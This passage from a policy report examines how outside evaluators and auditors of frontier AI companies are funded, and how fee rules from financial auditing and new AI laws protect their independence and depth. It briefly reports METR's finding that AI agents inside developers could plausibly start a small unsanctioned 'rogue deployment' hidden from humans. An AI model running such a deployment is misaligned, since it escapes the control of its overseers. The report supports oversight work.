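The tiers cover information and publication rather than payment, so who pays depends on the evaluator. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic provides the equipment and office space. Anthropic is discussing with METR and other non-profits whether those organizations could pilot some embedded evaluation with their own money.

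SecureBio worked on terms close to those of the first tier when it reviewed the section on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could veto or redact the review.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly under a partnership it describes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the testing of models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Anthropic says the money for such work should eventually come from a pooled fund or governments, but neither source exists yet. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

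Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, at least for cash. The operational part is harder to judge, because six METR employees use Anthropic's offices and hardware.

Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic's money. If Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of around $70 billion. The people at Faculty who run the project could depend on the money far more. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), so a public quarrel over a bad finding could disrupt its use of Claude Code as well as the evaluation contract.

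### What a developer can still take away

An auditor that loses a client loses the profit from later years, which can tempt it to stay silent about problems. METR would lose no profit if Anthropic stopped working with it, but it would lose access to Anthropic's systems. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government, and banks can't dismiss them.

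Even an evaluator that cares only about catching faults could be tempted not to publish one. For example, it might expect to find two serious faults a year at a developer over the next three years, and publishing a fault today might carry a 20% chance of losing access. Publishing would then mean missing an average of 1.2 future faults (0.2 × 2 × 3), which is more than the one fault it would reveal. But the same reasoning would justify hiding every later fault too, which would defeat the purpose of keeping access. Not publishing is more tempting if the evaluator can get the fault fixed by telling the developer privately. If a contractual guarantee of access cut the chance of losing it to 5%, publishing would mean missing an average of only 0.3 future faults.

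So far, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards worked. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but did neither.

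In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

These reviews are good evidence that an unpaid evaluator will publish awkward findings. They are weaker evidence of what would happen after a seriously damaging finding, because in the October and November reviews METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question of how high the risk was. Outsiders might also never have heard of a review that Anthropic vetoed under the old terms.

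Redactions can also weaken a report without changing its conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see.

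### The case against the AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter in 2026 on how embedded evaluators should work. The letter asks developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members are not, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. He compares this to oil companies' investors paying for the groups that check on oil companies.

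Gyges traces one such chain to METR. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it accounts for about 14% of that total.

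These ties mean that donors could have an interest in what METR finds, but they don't show that donors have influenced it. Donors could also create pressure to report alarming findings, because many of them give out of fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing alarming might struggle to raise money from them. Donors who own shares in AI companies and also fear AI have mixed motives, and it's hard to say which would be stronger.

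Bak-Coleman's other complaint is about people rather than donors. After his first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to its independence standard, AEF-1, which he examined in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings. A checklist covers, among other things, whether anyone works for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation.

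Bak-Coleman objects that this checklist question misses people who have just left a developer, recently consulted for one or are discussing a job with one. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company's research, and METR answered "No" to the question. That answer was correct because the evaluator didn't yet work for Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them.

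He also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI.

The objection about jobs seems the strongest, because a job offer can be worth more to one person than a client is to a firm. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose salary would quadruple. Someone earning $200,000 would gain $600,000 a year, more than the $480,000 that the largest client was worth to the auditor in the last section's example. METR's refusal of fees does not reduce this incentive. Bak-Coleman's preferred remedy, disclosure of competing interests, is easy to adopt because scientific journals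 already require it. PNAS, for example, asks its contributors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

A ban on hiring from developers would have much greater drawbacks, because people who have worked inside a developer probably know best where to look for problems. METR hired a senior economist from OpenAI in 2025. Bak-Coleman complains that METR later credited the economist on a report covering OpenAI without mentioning his old job in its AEF-1 checklist.

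### How evaluators answer

METR applies AEF-1, a standard that its own staff helped to write. METR's own policy on conflicts of interest requires staff to write down any potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

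When evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, readers can give their findings less weight, but they don't know how much less. METR's test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less because of a conflict. METR applies it to one assessment at a time, which makes most conflicts look smaller. Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of donors and former colleagues, and suspects that the outsider would trust the assessments less.

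In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), a METR employee giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" developers, because they don't make standard claims about safety that an outsider could check, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

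### Finding and reporting faults without a fee

Donor-funded evaluators can examine AI models in depth when developers give them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. In earlier projects, METR had less access and had to attach caveats to such claims. It wrote the progress report for donors and so had reason to stress its successes, but four competing companies did open their internal models to it. Competitors may be more willing to give this access to an evaluator that takes money from none of them.

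Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. A developer can therefore make an evaluation shallower by sharing less, even if the fee stays the same.

Staff numbers also limit depth. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, too few to place six at each of the six developers that made the White House pledge. Money seems a smaller problem. At $2,000 per person per day and 230 working days a year, the 36 evaluators would cost about $17 million a year excluding computing, so $71 million would pay for four years. But AI companies compete for the same people, and Barnes has written that the companies' soaring pay made METR's recruiting depend partly on its fundraising.

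Paid auditors could soon have far more resources. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest $2 billion, or $400 million a year, which is nearly three times what METR would raise in a year at its recent pace. Most of that money probably won't be spent looking for faults at Anthropic, but it could train many more evaluators than donors' money has so far.

Taking no fee probably helps most with reporting. In an invented example, a paid auditor has an 86% chance of finding a serious fault in 20 days and reports half of the faults it finds, so its audit quality is 43%. A donor-funded evaluator with fewer staff might have only a 60% chance of finding the fault, but if it reports 90% of what it finds, its audit quality is 54%. If the developer lets the evaluator see only half of the systems where the fault could be, the evaluator's audit quality falls to 27%. Nobody has compared the two kinds of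 evaluator on the same system.

A developer could also restrict a paid auditor's access. But if a law or a customer requires the developer to get a signed opinion, the auditor can refuse to sign until it sees more. An evaluator that the developer invites voluntarily can only complain in public or leave.

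## Rules on audit fees and audit time

Rules have governed accountants' pay for decades, and lawmakers have begun to copy some of them into AI laws. Most of these rules limit how an auditor can earn money from a client, and very few require the auditor to spend more time on the work.

### Fees that depend on the result

Financial auditors in the United States and the EU can't charge contingent fees for an audit. The SEC doesn't consider an auditor independent if it accepts one from an audit client. The EU ban covers every audit required by law. For listed companies, banks and insurers, it also covers fees tied to the outcome of a transaction, so an auditor couldn't earn a bonus if the client's share sale went ahead.

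The ban removes the most direct reward for silence, but it doesn't affect what the client might pay next year. In the earlier example, the ban leads the auditor with the smaller client to report the fault, but the auditor with the $800,000 client still stays silent to protect its future profit.

The ban on contingent fees is so widespread that researchers have few audits with such fees to compare, which makes its effects hard to measure.

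A client can also get much the same result without a contingent fee. Before 2008, a credit rating agency often reviewed a mortgage-backed security for free and earned most of its fee only if the issuer hired it for the final rating. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three largest agencies to agree to charge for the early review whether or not they were hired. An AI company could similarly ask three evaluators for an informal first look and hire the most lenient one, and a ban on contingent fees wouldn't stop it.

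### Dependence on one client

Under the international ethics code for accountants, which many countries adopt or adapt, an outside accountant has to review an audit if a listed company or other public-interest client provides more than 15% of the audit firm's income for two years in a row. The review has to take place before the firm issues its opinion for the second year. After five years above 15%, the firm generally has to resign. For other clients, the code requires an outside review after five years above 30%.

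EU law uses the same 15% threshold, but its requirements apply only after an auditor has received more than that share of its fees from one client for three years in a row. The auditor must then discuss the risk to its independence with the client's audit committee, which considers whether another auditor should review the work. If the share stays above 15%, the committee can keep the auditor for at most two more years.

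The threshold hardly affects large firms. Accenture could earn about $10.5 billion a year from one AI developer before reaching it, but a small specialist could reach it quickly. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies that signed the White House pledge would be over the threshold with each of them. The ethics code would then require it to drop all six after five years, which would be impractical in a market with so few evaluators.

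Research on financial audits is fairly reassuring about fee dependence. Reynolds and Francis (2001) studied local offices of the five largest American firms and found no sign that auditors went easier on clients that mattered more to their office. If anything, they were stricter with them, probably because a large client's collapse brings larger lawsuits. AI auditors face few lawsuits, so this finding may not apply to them.

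### Other services and published fees

The EU also limits what an auditor can earn from selling non-audit services to a public-interest client. It bans some of these services. If the auditor sells permitted ones for three years in a row, its fees for them can't then exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years.

Capping other services at 70% of the average audit fee discourages auditors from selling cheap audits to win other work. An auditor whose audit fee averages €1 million can sell up to €700,000 of other services a year. If the average fee were €600,000, the limit would be €420,000. The ethics code also bars firms from letting other services influence the audit fee, except for genuine savings from knowing the client better.

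Researchers disagree on how much harm auditors do by selling non-audit services to the companies they audit. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that American companies that bought more of these services had larger abnormal accruals. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew reported in 2003 that this link mostly disappeared after they controlled better for company performance. Researchers have more recently found harm only at audit offices under fee pressure, which gives some support to a cap on these sales that tightens when the audit fee falls.

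American listed companies have had to publish their audit fees since 2001, and the EU has similar rules for large companies. Dye argued that publishing the fee should make it harder for a client to buy leniency by overpaying, but the evidence on first-year discounts only partly supports him. One drawback of publication is that a company that finds it pays more than its competitors has a strong argument for a lower fee, even if its audit is harder to do.

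In November 2024 the US audit regulator adopted a rule that would have made large audit firms disclose figures such as the share of audit hours worked by partners and managers. The regulator withdrew the rule in February 2025, before the SEC had approved it.

### Rules on price

Rules on price are rarer, partly because they can conflict with competition law. American accountants' code once barred them from bidding against each other on price, but they dropped the rule in 1972 after the Justice Department challenged it. Texas now bans audit fees below cost.

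The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany's minimum fees for architects and engineers in 2019. The court accepted that minimum fees can protect quality. However, Germany let people without professional qualifications do the same planning work, so its minimum fees weren't a consistent way to protect quality. A minimum fee for AI audits in the EU could face the same objection as long as anyone can sell these audits.

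Germany's rule for auditors seems better designed. If an audit fee is seriously out of proportion to the work, the auditor must be able to show its professional chamber that it spent adequate time and used qualified staff. An efficient auditor can still charge little. EU law also requires auditors to devote "sufficient time" to every audit but doesn't give a number.

From 2010, provincial authorities in China set benchmark prices for audits, and audit firms had to charge within a range around them. Firms could base the price on the client's assets or revenue, or on hours worked.

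A price floor probably helps only when fees are too low to cover the work. Above that level, in the fixed-fee example, a higher floor would increase profit but not testing. A floor can also raise low fees that did no harm, such as those discounted by partners who already know the client.

China has since turned to the way companies choose their auditors. Under rules from 2023 for listed and state-owned companies, price can count for at most 15% of a bidder's marks, while the firm's quality management must count for at least 40%. The price marks also depend on how close a bid is to the average:

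price marks = 15 × (1 − |bid − average bid| / average bid)

Suppose three firms bid 600,000, 900,000 and 1.2 million yuan. The average is 900,000, so the middle bidder gets all 15 marks and the other two get 10 each. The cheapest firm loses five marks for its low price, even if it can charge less because it is more efficient. Bidders could also move the average by agreeing on their bids in advance.

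The same rules require a listed company to explain any fall of 20% or more in its audit fee. The 14% cut that KPMG got from Grant Thornton would have been too small to require an explanation. A company could also cut its fee by 19% every year without explaining it, and after three years would be paying about half the original fee.

### Korea's standard audit hours

Korea is the clearest example of a country that regulates audit time. After a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, it rewrote its audit law, and the new version took effect in November 2018. The law lets the accountants' institute set standard audit hours, the time an auditor should spend on a company of a given type and size. The institute must review the standard every three years. If a company's audit takes far fewer hours than the standard, the securities regulator can choose the company's next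 auditor.

Korean auditors must attach a record of their hours, broken down by staff level, to the audit report, so outsiders can check the hours. Without the breakdown, a firm could meet the standard by sending trainees.

In the fixed-fee example, the auditor would have stopped after seven days, with a 50% chance of finding the fault. A minimum of 16 days would raise that chance to 80% if the nine extra days were as useful as the first seven. If the auditor staffs the extra days with juniors who find faults half as fast, the chance is about 68%. If it records the extra days without working them, the chance stays at 50%. A minimum could tempt auditors to do this. Tight budgets have led British auditors to misreport their time in the other direction, by hiding hours they had worked.

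Audit hours and fees rose after the reform, but fees rose faster, roughly doubling for listed companies within about five years. The higher hourly fee may have mattered as much as the extra hours, since in the older Korean records, low hourly fees were associated with worse accounts. A rule that forced auditors to work longer for the same total fee would have lowered the hourly fee.

It is hard to tell how much the standard hours improved audits, because Korea changed other rules at the same time. Listed companies can now choose their auditor for six years, after which the regulator assigns one for the next three. Larger companies also began to need an audit of their internal controls, which takes extra hours regardless of the standard.

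Assigned auditors could account for much of any improvement. In 2009, Kim and Yi found that under an older, narrower scheme, Korean companies with auditors picked by the regulator had lower abnormal accruals than companies that picked their own. That fits the results from Gujarat. Assigned auditors could also explain part of the rise in fees, since a company can't easily refuse an auditor the regulator has chosen, and many companies complained about the prices.

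An earlier Korean reform suggests that more audit hours may not mean better audits. From 2006, Korea required companies to change audit firms regularly. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that audit hours and fees rose, but abnormal accruals at the companies that had to switch didn't change significantly. The new auditors probably spent some of the extra time learning about their clients.

A standard like Korea's would need adapting for AI, because it would have counted the days the researchers spent at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation but not the $400,000 of computing.

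### Online platforms and hiring tools

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers AI where a platform's legal duties involve it, such as the duty to assess the risks of its recommendation algorithms.

The auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor also can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, has to promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules address several incentives to stay silent about problems, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

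Article 37 also does a little to protect the depth of audits. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and an auditor who couldn't examine something must explain why. The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, which a few interviews wouldn't provide. Article 37 doesn't set a minimum number of audit hours or require anyone to publish the fee.

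Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024, and several contained negative conclusions, so auditors do sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. But nobody repeated the auditors' tests the way the second teams did in Gujarat, so the reports don't show how much the auditors missed or left out.

New York City's rules on hiring tools are simpler. An auditor can't have worked on the tool, or have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a significant financial interest in either, during the audit. The rules don't mention contingent fees, although a fee that depended on the result might well count as a financial interest. They specify the calculation the auditor must make but let the auditor decide how much time to spend on it.

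### The Illinois act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, lets developers pay their auditors, but a developer "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results" of the audit. A developer also can't hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party".

The act's definitions don't include "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but it's less clear whether Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, one of its large customers, does. The ban applies to the audit firm and the developer, so an individual auditor who owns the developer's shares may not break it. However, the report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit.

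The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For a financial audit, that phrase refers to a detailed set of standards, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI. The audit provisions set no minimum hours or fee and do not require either figure to be published. The report must name the people involved and describe their method and the information they reviewed, so a reader could learn how many people worked on an audit but not how long they spent on it.

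The auditor does get a right to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These precautions are sensible but slow the work. If they made each day a quarter less productive, an auditor paid for 20 days would find the fault in the earlier example 78% of the time instead of 86%. An auditor on a fixed fee would have to pay for any extra days itself.

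The Illinois audit is harder to narrow than a voluntary one because the client can't shrink the scope below what the act lists. The auditor has to check whether the developer has complied with all of the act's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency, including how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. But much of what the auditor checks depends on the developer's own safety framework. If a developer has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can check that it did. If it has promised only to consider such tests, the auditor has much less to check, and the audit will be cheaper.

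The developer has to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, which makes it harder to pay for an audit and then hide it, as some New York employers did. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details first, but the published copy has to describe and justify the redactions as far as possible. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get the redacted version.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues give roughly the same amount as the lowest price for an audit at the second of their four levels. The fines alone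 therefore give a developer little reason to buy a deep audit.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 creates a scheme for recognising expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A state agency must write the criteria for them by 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but bans contingent fees in nearly the same words as Illinois. The organisations can't depend on the assessed company for their operations or management, and they must report changes in funding that affect their independence each year.

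"Reasonable market rates" is the closest any of the American AI laws here comes to regulating price. It probably works better against overpayment than underpayment, since the market rate in Gujarat was only about 60% of the cost of a proper audit. California's agency will also struggle to find out the market rate, because AI audit fees are mostly private and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them.

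SB 813 sets no minimum amount of work and doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft would have given companies a strong reason to hire one, by making certification a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change was probably an improvement, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth the same to the buyer however little work went into it.

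AB 1405, which creates the state's register of AI auditors, covers audits of whether a company's controls on its AI meet state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take the job if a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" is likely to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself disqualify an auditor. Auditors also can't audit their own work, so a firm couldn't build a client's AI controls and then certify them.

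The law doesn't expressly ban contingent fees, although they would probably fail its general test. Accountants can comply by following their profession's own standards, which ban such fees. The agency could add a similar ban for other auditors, since the law lets it adopt further standards on independence.

California's AB 1405 is stricter than METR's standard, AEF-1, about auditors taking jobs with clients. Nobody working on an audit can seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client during the audit. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while helping to assess its research would have broken this rule if the assessment had been an audit under AB 1405. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that provision, so auditors can negotiate with the client once the audit ends.

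The law's most useful rule on depth requires auditors to disclose in their report "any matters within the scope of the audit that were not assessed", along with material gaps in their evidence or access. If a contract covers three systems and the auditor runs out of money after two, the auditor has to disclose that the third was not assessed. But if the client cut the third system from the contract to save money, it was never in scope and the auditor doesn't have to mention it. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish it.

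AB 1405 sets no minimum fee or hours. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register, which would end its business in these audits. If the state uses this penalty, auditors who have little to fear from lawsuits would have more reason to speak up. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, which could make it more likely to be exposed.

### The White House accord

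The pledge of 29 September 2026 is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

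The only protection for the auditor's judgment in these promises is the word "independent", which the accord doesn't define. A developer could hire a firm that already sells it consulting, or agree to pay a bonus for a clean report, and still claim to have kept its promises. The reported terms don't set a minimum fee or amount of work. The deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a contract for a very short audit would meet it.

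The accord's board committee could help if it has the power to choose the auditor and set the fee. In American listed companies, the audit committee has to hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor, so that managers don't control the fee of the firm that checks their accounts. The accord's committee evaluates reports, but if managers still choose the auditor and negotiate the fee, they will keep the influence over the audit that the American rule is meant to limit.

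Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. A company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment.

### Which problems the rules address

| Rule | Reporting | Hours | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on contingent fees | Yes | No | No |
| 15% threshold for one client | Yes | No | No |
| EU cap on other services | Yes | Slightly, by discouraging cheap audits that win other work | No |
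| Published fees | Partly | Partly, since outsiders can see large cuts | No |
| Korea's standard hours | No | Yes | No |
| China's rules for choosing auditors | No | Partly, by limiting the weight of price | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Partly, through reasonable assurance | Yes, the law sets the duties to check |
| Illinois act | Yes | Only through general auditing standards | Partly, but developers write their own frameworks |
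| California SB 813 | Yes | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Yes | No | Partly, through disclosure of gaps |
| White House accord | Only through the word "independent" | No | No |

Rules that protect only reporting can still leave an audit weak. Suppose an auditor paid for five days has a 39% chance of finding a serious fault and reports half of the faults it finds. Its audit quality, the chance that it both finds and reports the fault, is then about 20%. Rules that raised reporting to 90% would raise quality to 35%. Paying for 20 days without improving reporting would raise it to 43%, and doing both would raise it to about 77%.

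Lawmakers probably favour rules on reporting because such rules are easier to write and enforce. A regulator can check compliance with a ban on contingent fees by reading the contract. To judge whether an auditor worked long enough, the regulator has to know how long such an audit normally takes. Korea had years of records of audit hours when it set its standard, and certifiers of AI management systems have a table of audit days based on headcount. Nobody has comparable records for audits of frontier models, and none of the American AI laws requires auditors to start keeping them.

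## Fee designs that could protect depth

Most existing fee rules help an auditor report a fault it has already found. Several proposals go further and would change who hires the auditor, where the money comes from, or what the auditor gains by working another day.

A hypothetical audit with a budget of $24,000 makes the fee designs easier to compare. The fault is as easy to find as the one in the earlier example, so the chance of finding it after d days is 1 − e^(−0.1d). Each day of work costs the auditor $800, and the auditor normally bills $1,200 for it. Missing the fault costs the auditor $16,000 on average, unless the fee design changes that amount.

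Under a plain fixed fee, the auditor stops after about seven days, with a 50% chance of having found the fault. By then it has spent about $5,500 of the $24,000 budget. The full budget would pay for a much deeper audit, but the auditor has no reason to carry one out.

### An industry levy and assigned auditors

Developers could pay into a common fund whose manager picks and pays the auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six companies would raise $60 million to $300 million a year. METR puts a rigorous two-month study at over $10 million, so even $300 million would pay for fewer than thirty such studies.

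In this plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, and auditors would rotate between companies. But contributions would be voluntary, so a developer could stop contributing after a bad report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. This proposal has the same weakness, because paying the fee would be optional for companies.

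*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law requiring developers to pay for audits. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan of their tests, and a committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. A developer could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't choose its auditor.

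The main precedent for proposals to have a fund pay and assign auditors is the US audit regulator, which collects compulsory fees from listed companies. Those fees pay for the regulator, though, and the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The precedent shows that a government can collect the money, but not that a fund can assign auditors well. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can order an outside review of a financial firm at the firm's expense and sometimes appoints the reviewer itself. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded through a trust that started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

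The best evidence still comes from Gujarat, where the fund was introduced together with higher fees and repeat measurements. The fund probably made auditors more willing to report what they found, but it wouldn't necessarily make them look harder.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying auditors a fixed fee in instalments, at milestones such as finishing data collection and delivering the final report. Auditors would still earn nothing for an extra day, so the auditor in the example would still stop after seven days if the plan allowed it. They would have to follow an approved plan to be paid, so the audit's depth would depend on that plan. A fund manager who wanted to save money could approve plans that require little work.

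### Contracts that fix the days and the computing

A contract can also state how many days the auditor must work, whoever pays for them. At $1,200 a day, $24,000 buys twenty days and an 86% chance of finding the fault. The auditor earns $400 after costs on each of those days but would earn nothing on a twenty-first, so the depth of the audit depends heavily on how many days the contract requires.

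Shevlane and others suggest that standards or laws could set a minimum length for testing frontier models before release, including the time outside auditors get. A report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes this suggestion. Brundage and colleagues say outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. They think limits on time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous work.

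A minimum would also help careful auditors win contracts, because rivals couldn't underbid them by planning a two-day job. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, similarly calls for rules that stop auditors who do the work properly from being undercut. Auditors have an interest in such rules, but the problem can be real, as in Gujarat, where prices were too low to pay for a proper audit.

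There is little evidence that requiring a minimum number of audit days protects depth. The study of audits of US federal money gives a reason to avoid fixed fees, but it didn't test minimum days. Korea introduced standard hours along with other rule changes, so their effects can't be separated. Auditors could also meet a minimum by sending trainees or working slowly.

Developers can also waste an auditor's days, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues describe very low limits on how fast evaluators can query a model, software errors that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that make earlier results useless. If an auditor loses five of its twenty days this way, the chance of finding the fault drops from 86% to 78%. The contract could count only the days when the auditor had working access to an unchanged model.

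Computing needs its own budget. Suppose each day of testing also uses $400 of computing. An auditor that pays for this out of a fixed fee spends $1,200 a day, so it stops after three days instead of seven and has a 25% chance of finding the fault. If the client pays for days and computing separately, $24,000 covers fifteen days of testing and the computing they use, which gives a 78% chance.

Someone still has to supply the computing power for an audit. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack ran on credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. A fund could buy the credits instead. The contract should also set how fast the auditor can use them, since a large budget is of little use if the rate limit is low. Unspent credits should go back to whoever paid for them, because an auditor that could keep them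 would profit from running fewer tests.

### A reserve for follow-up work

Auditors often learn what they should have tested only after an audit has begun. METR's return visits to OpenAI produced much better evidence, but they happened only because OpenAI invited the researchers back. If the original fee had included a reserve for follow-up work, METR could have decided to return without asking OpenAI or negotiating for more money.

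A reserve works best when many audits share it. Suppose a fund has $24,000 for each of ten audits, which would buy twenty days per system. It buys sixteen days for each and keeps the remaining $48,000, enough for forty more days. Auditors notice something odd in four of the ten systems and spend ten extra days on each.

If the odd signs point to the systems that have faults, the auditors have a 93% chance of finding each fault, compared with 86% if they had spread the days evenly. If the signs mean nothing, the average chance is 85%, so waiting to see where the extra days were needed has lowered the fund's chance of finding a fault by only about one percentage point.

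Auditors may always find a reason to draw on the reserve, since each extra day earns them $400. Paying for those days at cost removes the profit. A busy auditor would then use the reserve only when it expected to find something, because its staff could earn it more on another job.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund with a reserve for retests, incidents and attempts to reproduce results. The fund would release this money when there is documented evidence of a risk, and the auditor could not draw on it alone. Neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto the work. Having to justify each request would prevent some waste, but it could use up days when an auditor has only a short period of access. A sensible compromise might let the auditor spend a small amount freely and ask the fund for more.

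A reserve to pay for extra audit days would help only if the contract also guaranteed the auditor access on those days, since the developer could otherwise refuse to let the auditor back in. No one seems to have tested such a reserve in AI or financial auditing.

### Repeating a random sample of audits

Repeat audits give an auditor on a fixed fee a reason to keep working, because someone may discover what it missed. Suppose they raise the auditor's expected cost of missing the fault from $16,000 to $40,000. The auditor then works about 16 days and has an 80% chance of finding the fault. This holds even if a tenth of the budget pays for the repeat audits, because the size of the fixed fee doesn't affect when the auditor stops. The remaining $21,600 still covers the auditor's work and risk.

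A tenth of the budget, $2,400 per audit, pays for repeating one audit in ten if a repeat costs as much as the original. A second team that works for twenty days has an 86% chance of finding a fault that the first team missed, so a team that misses a fault has a little under a 9% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to be about $280,000 to add $24,000 to the expected cost of a miss.

A regulator probably couldn't fine a small auditor about $280,000 for an honest mistake. It could withhold future work instead, but the auditor makes only about $8,700 on each audit, so it would have to lose about 32 audits to match that fine. This threat would work on a firm that expected to do dozens of audits, but not on one that did five a year.

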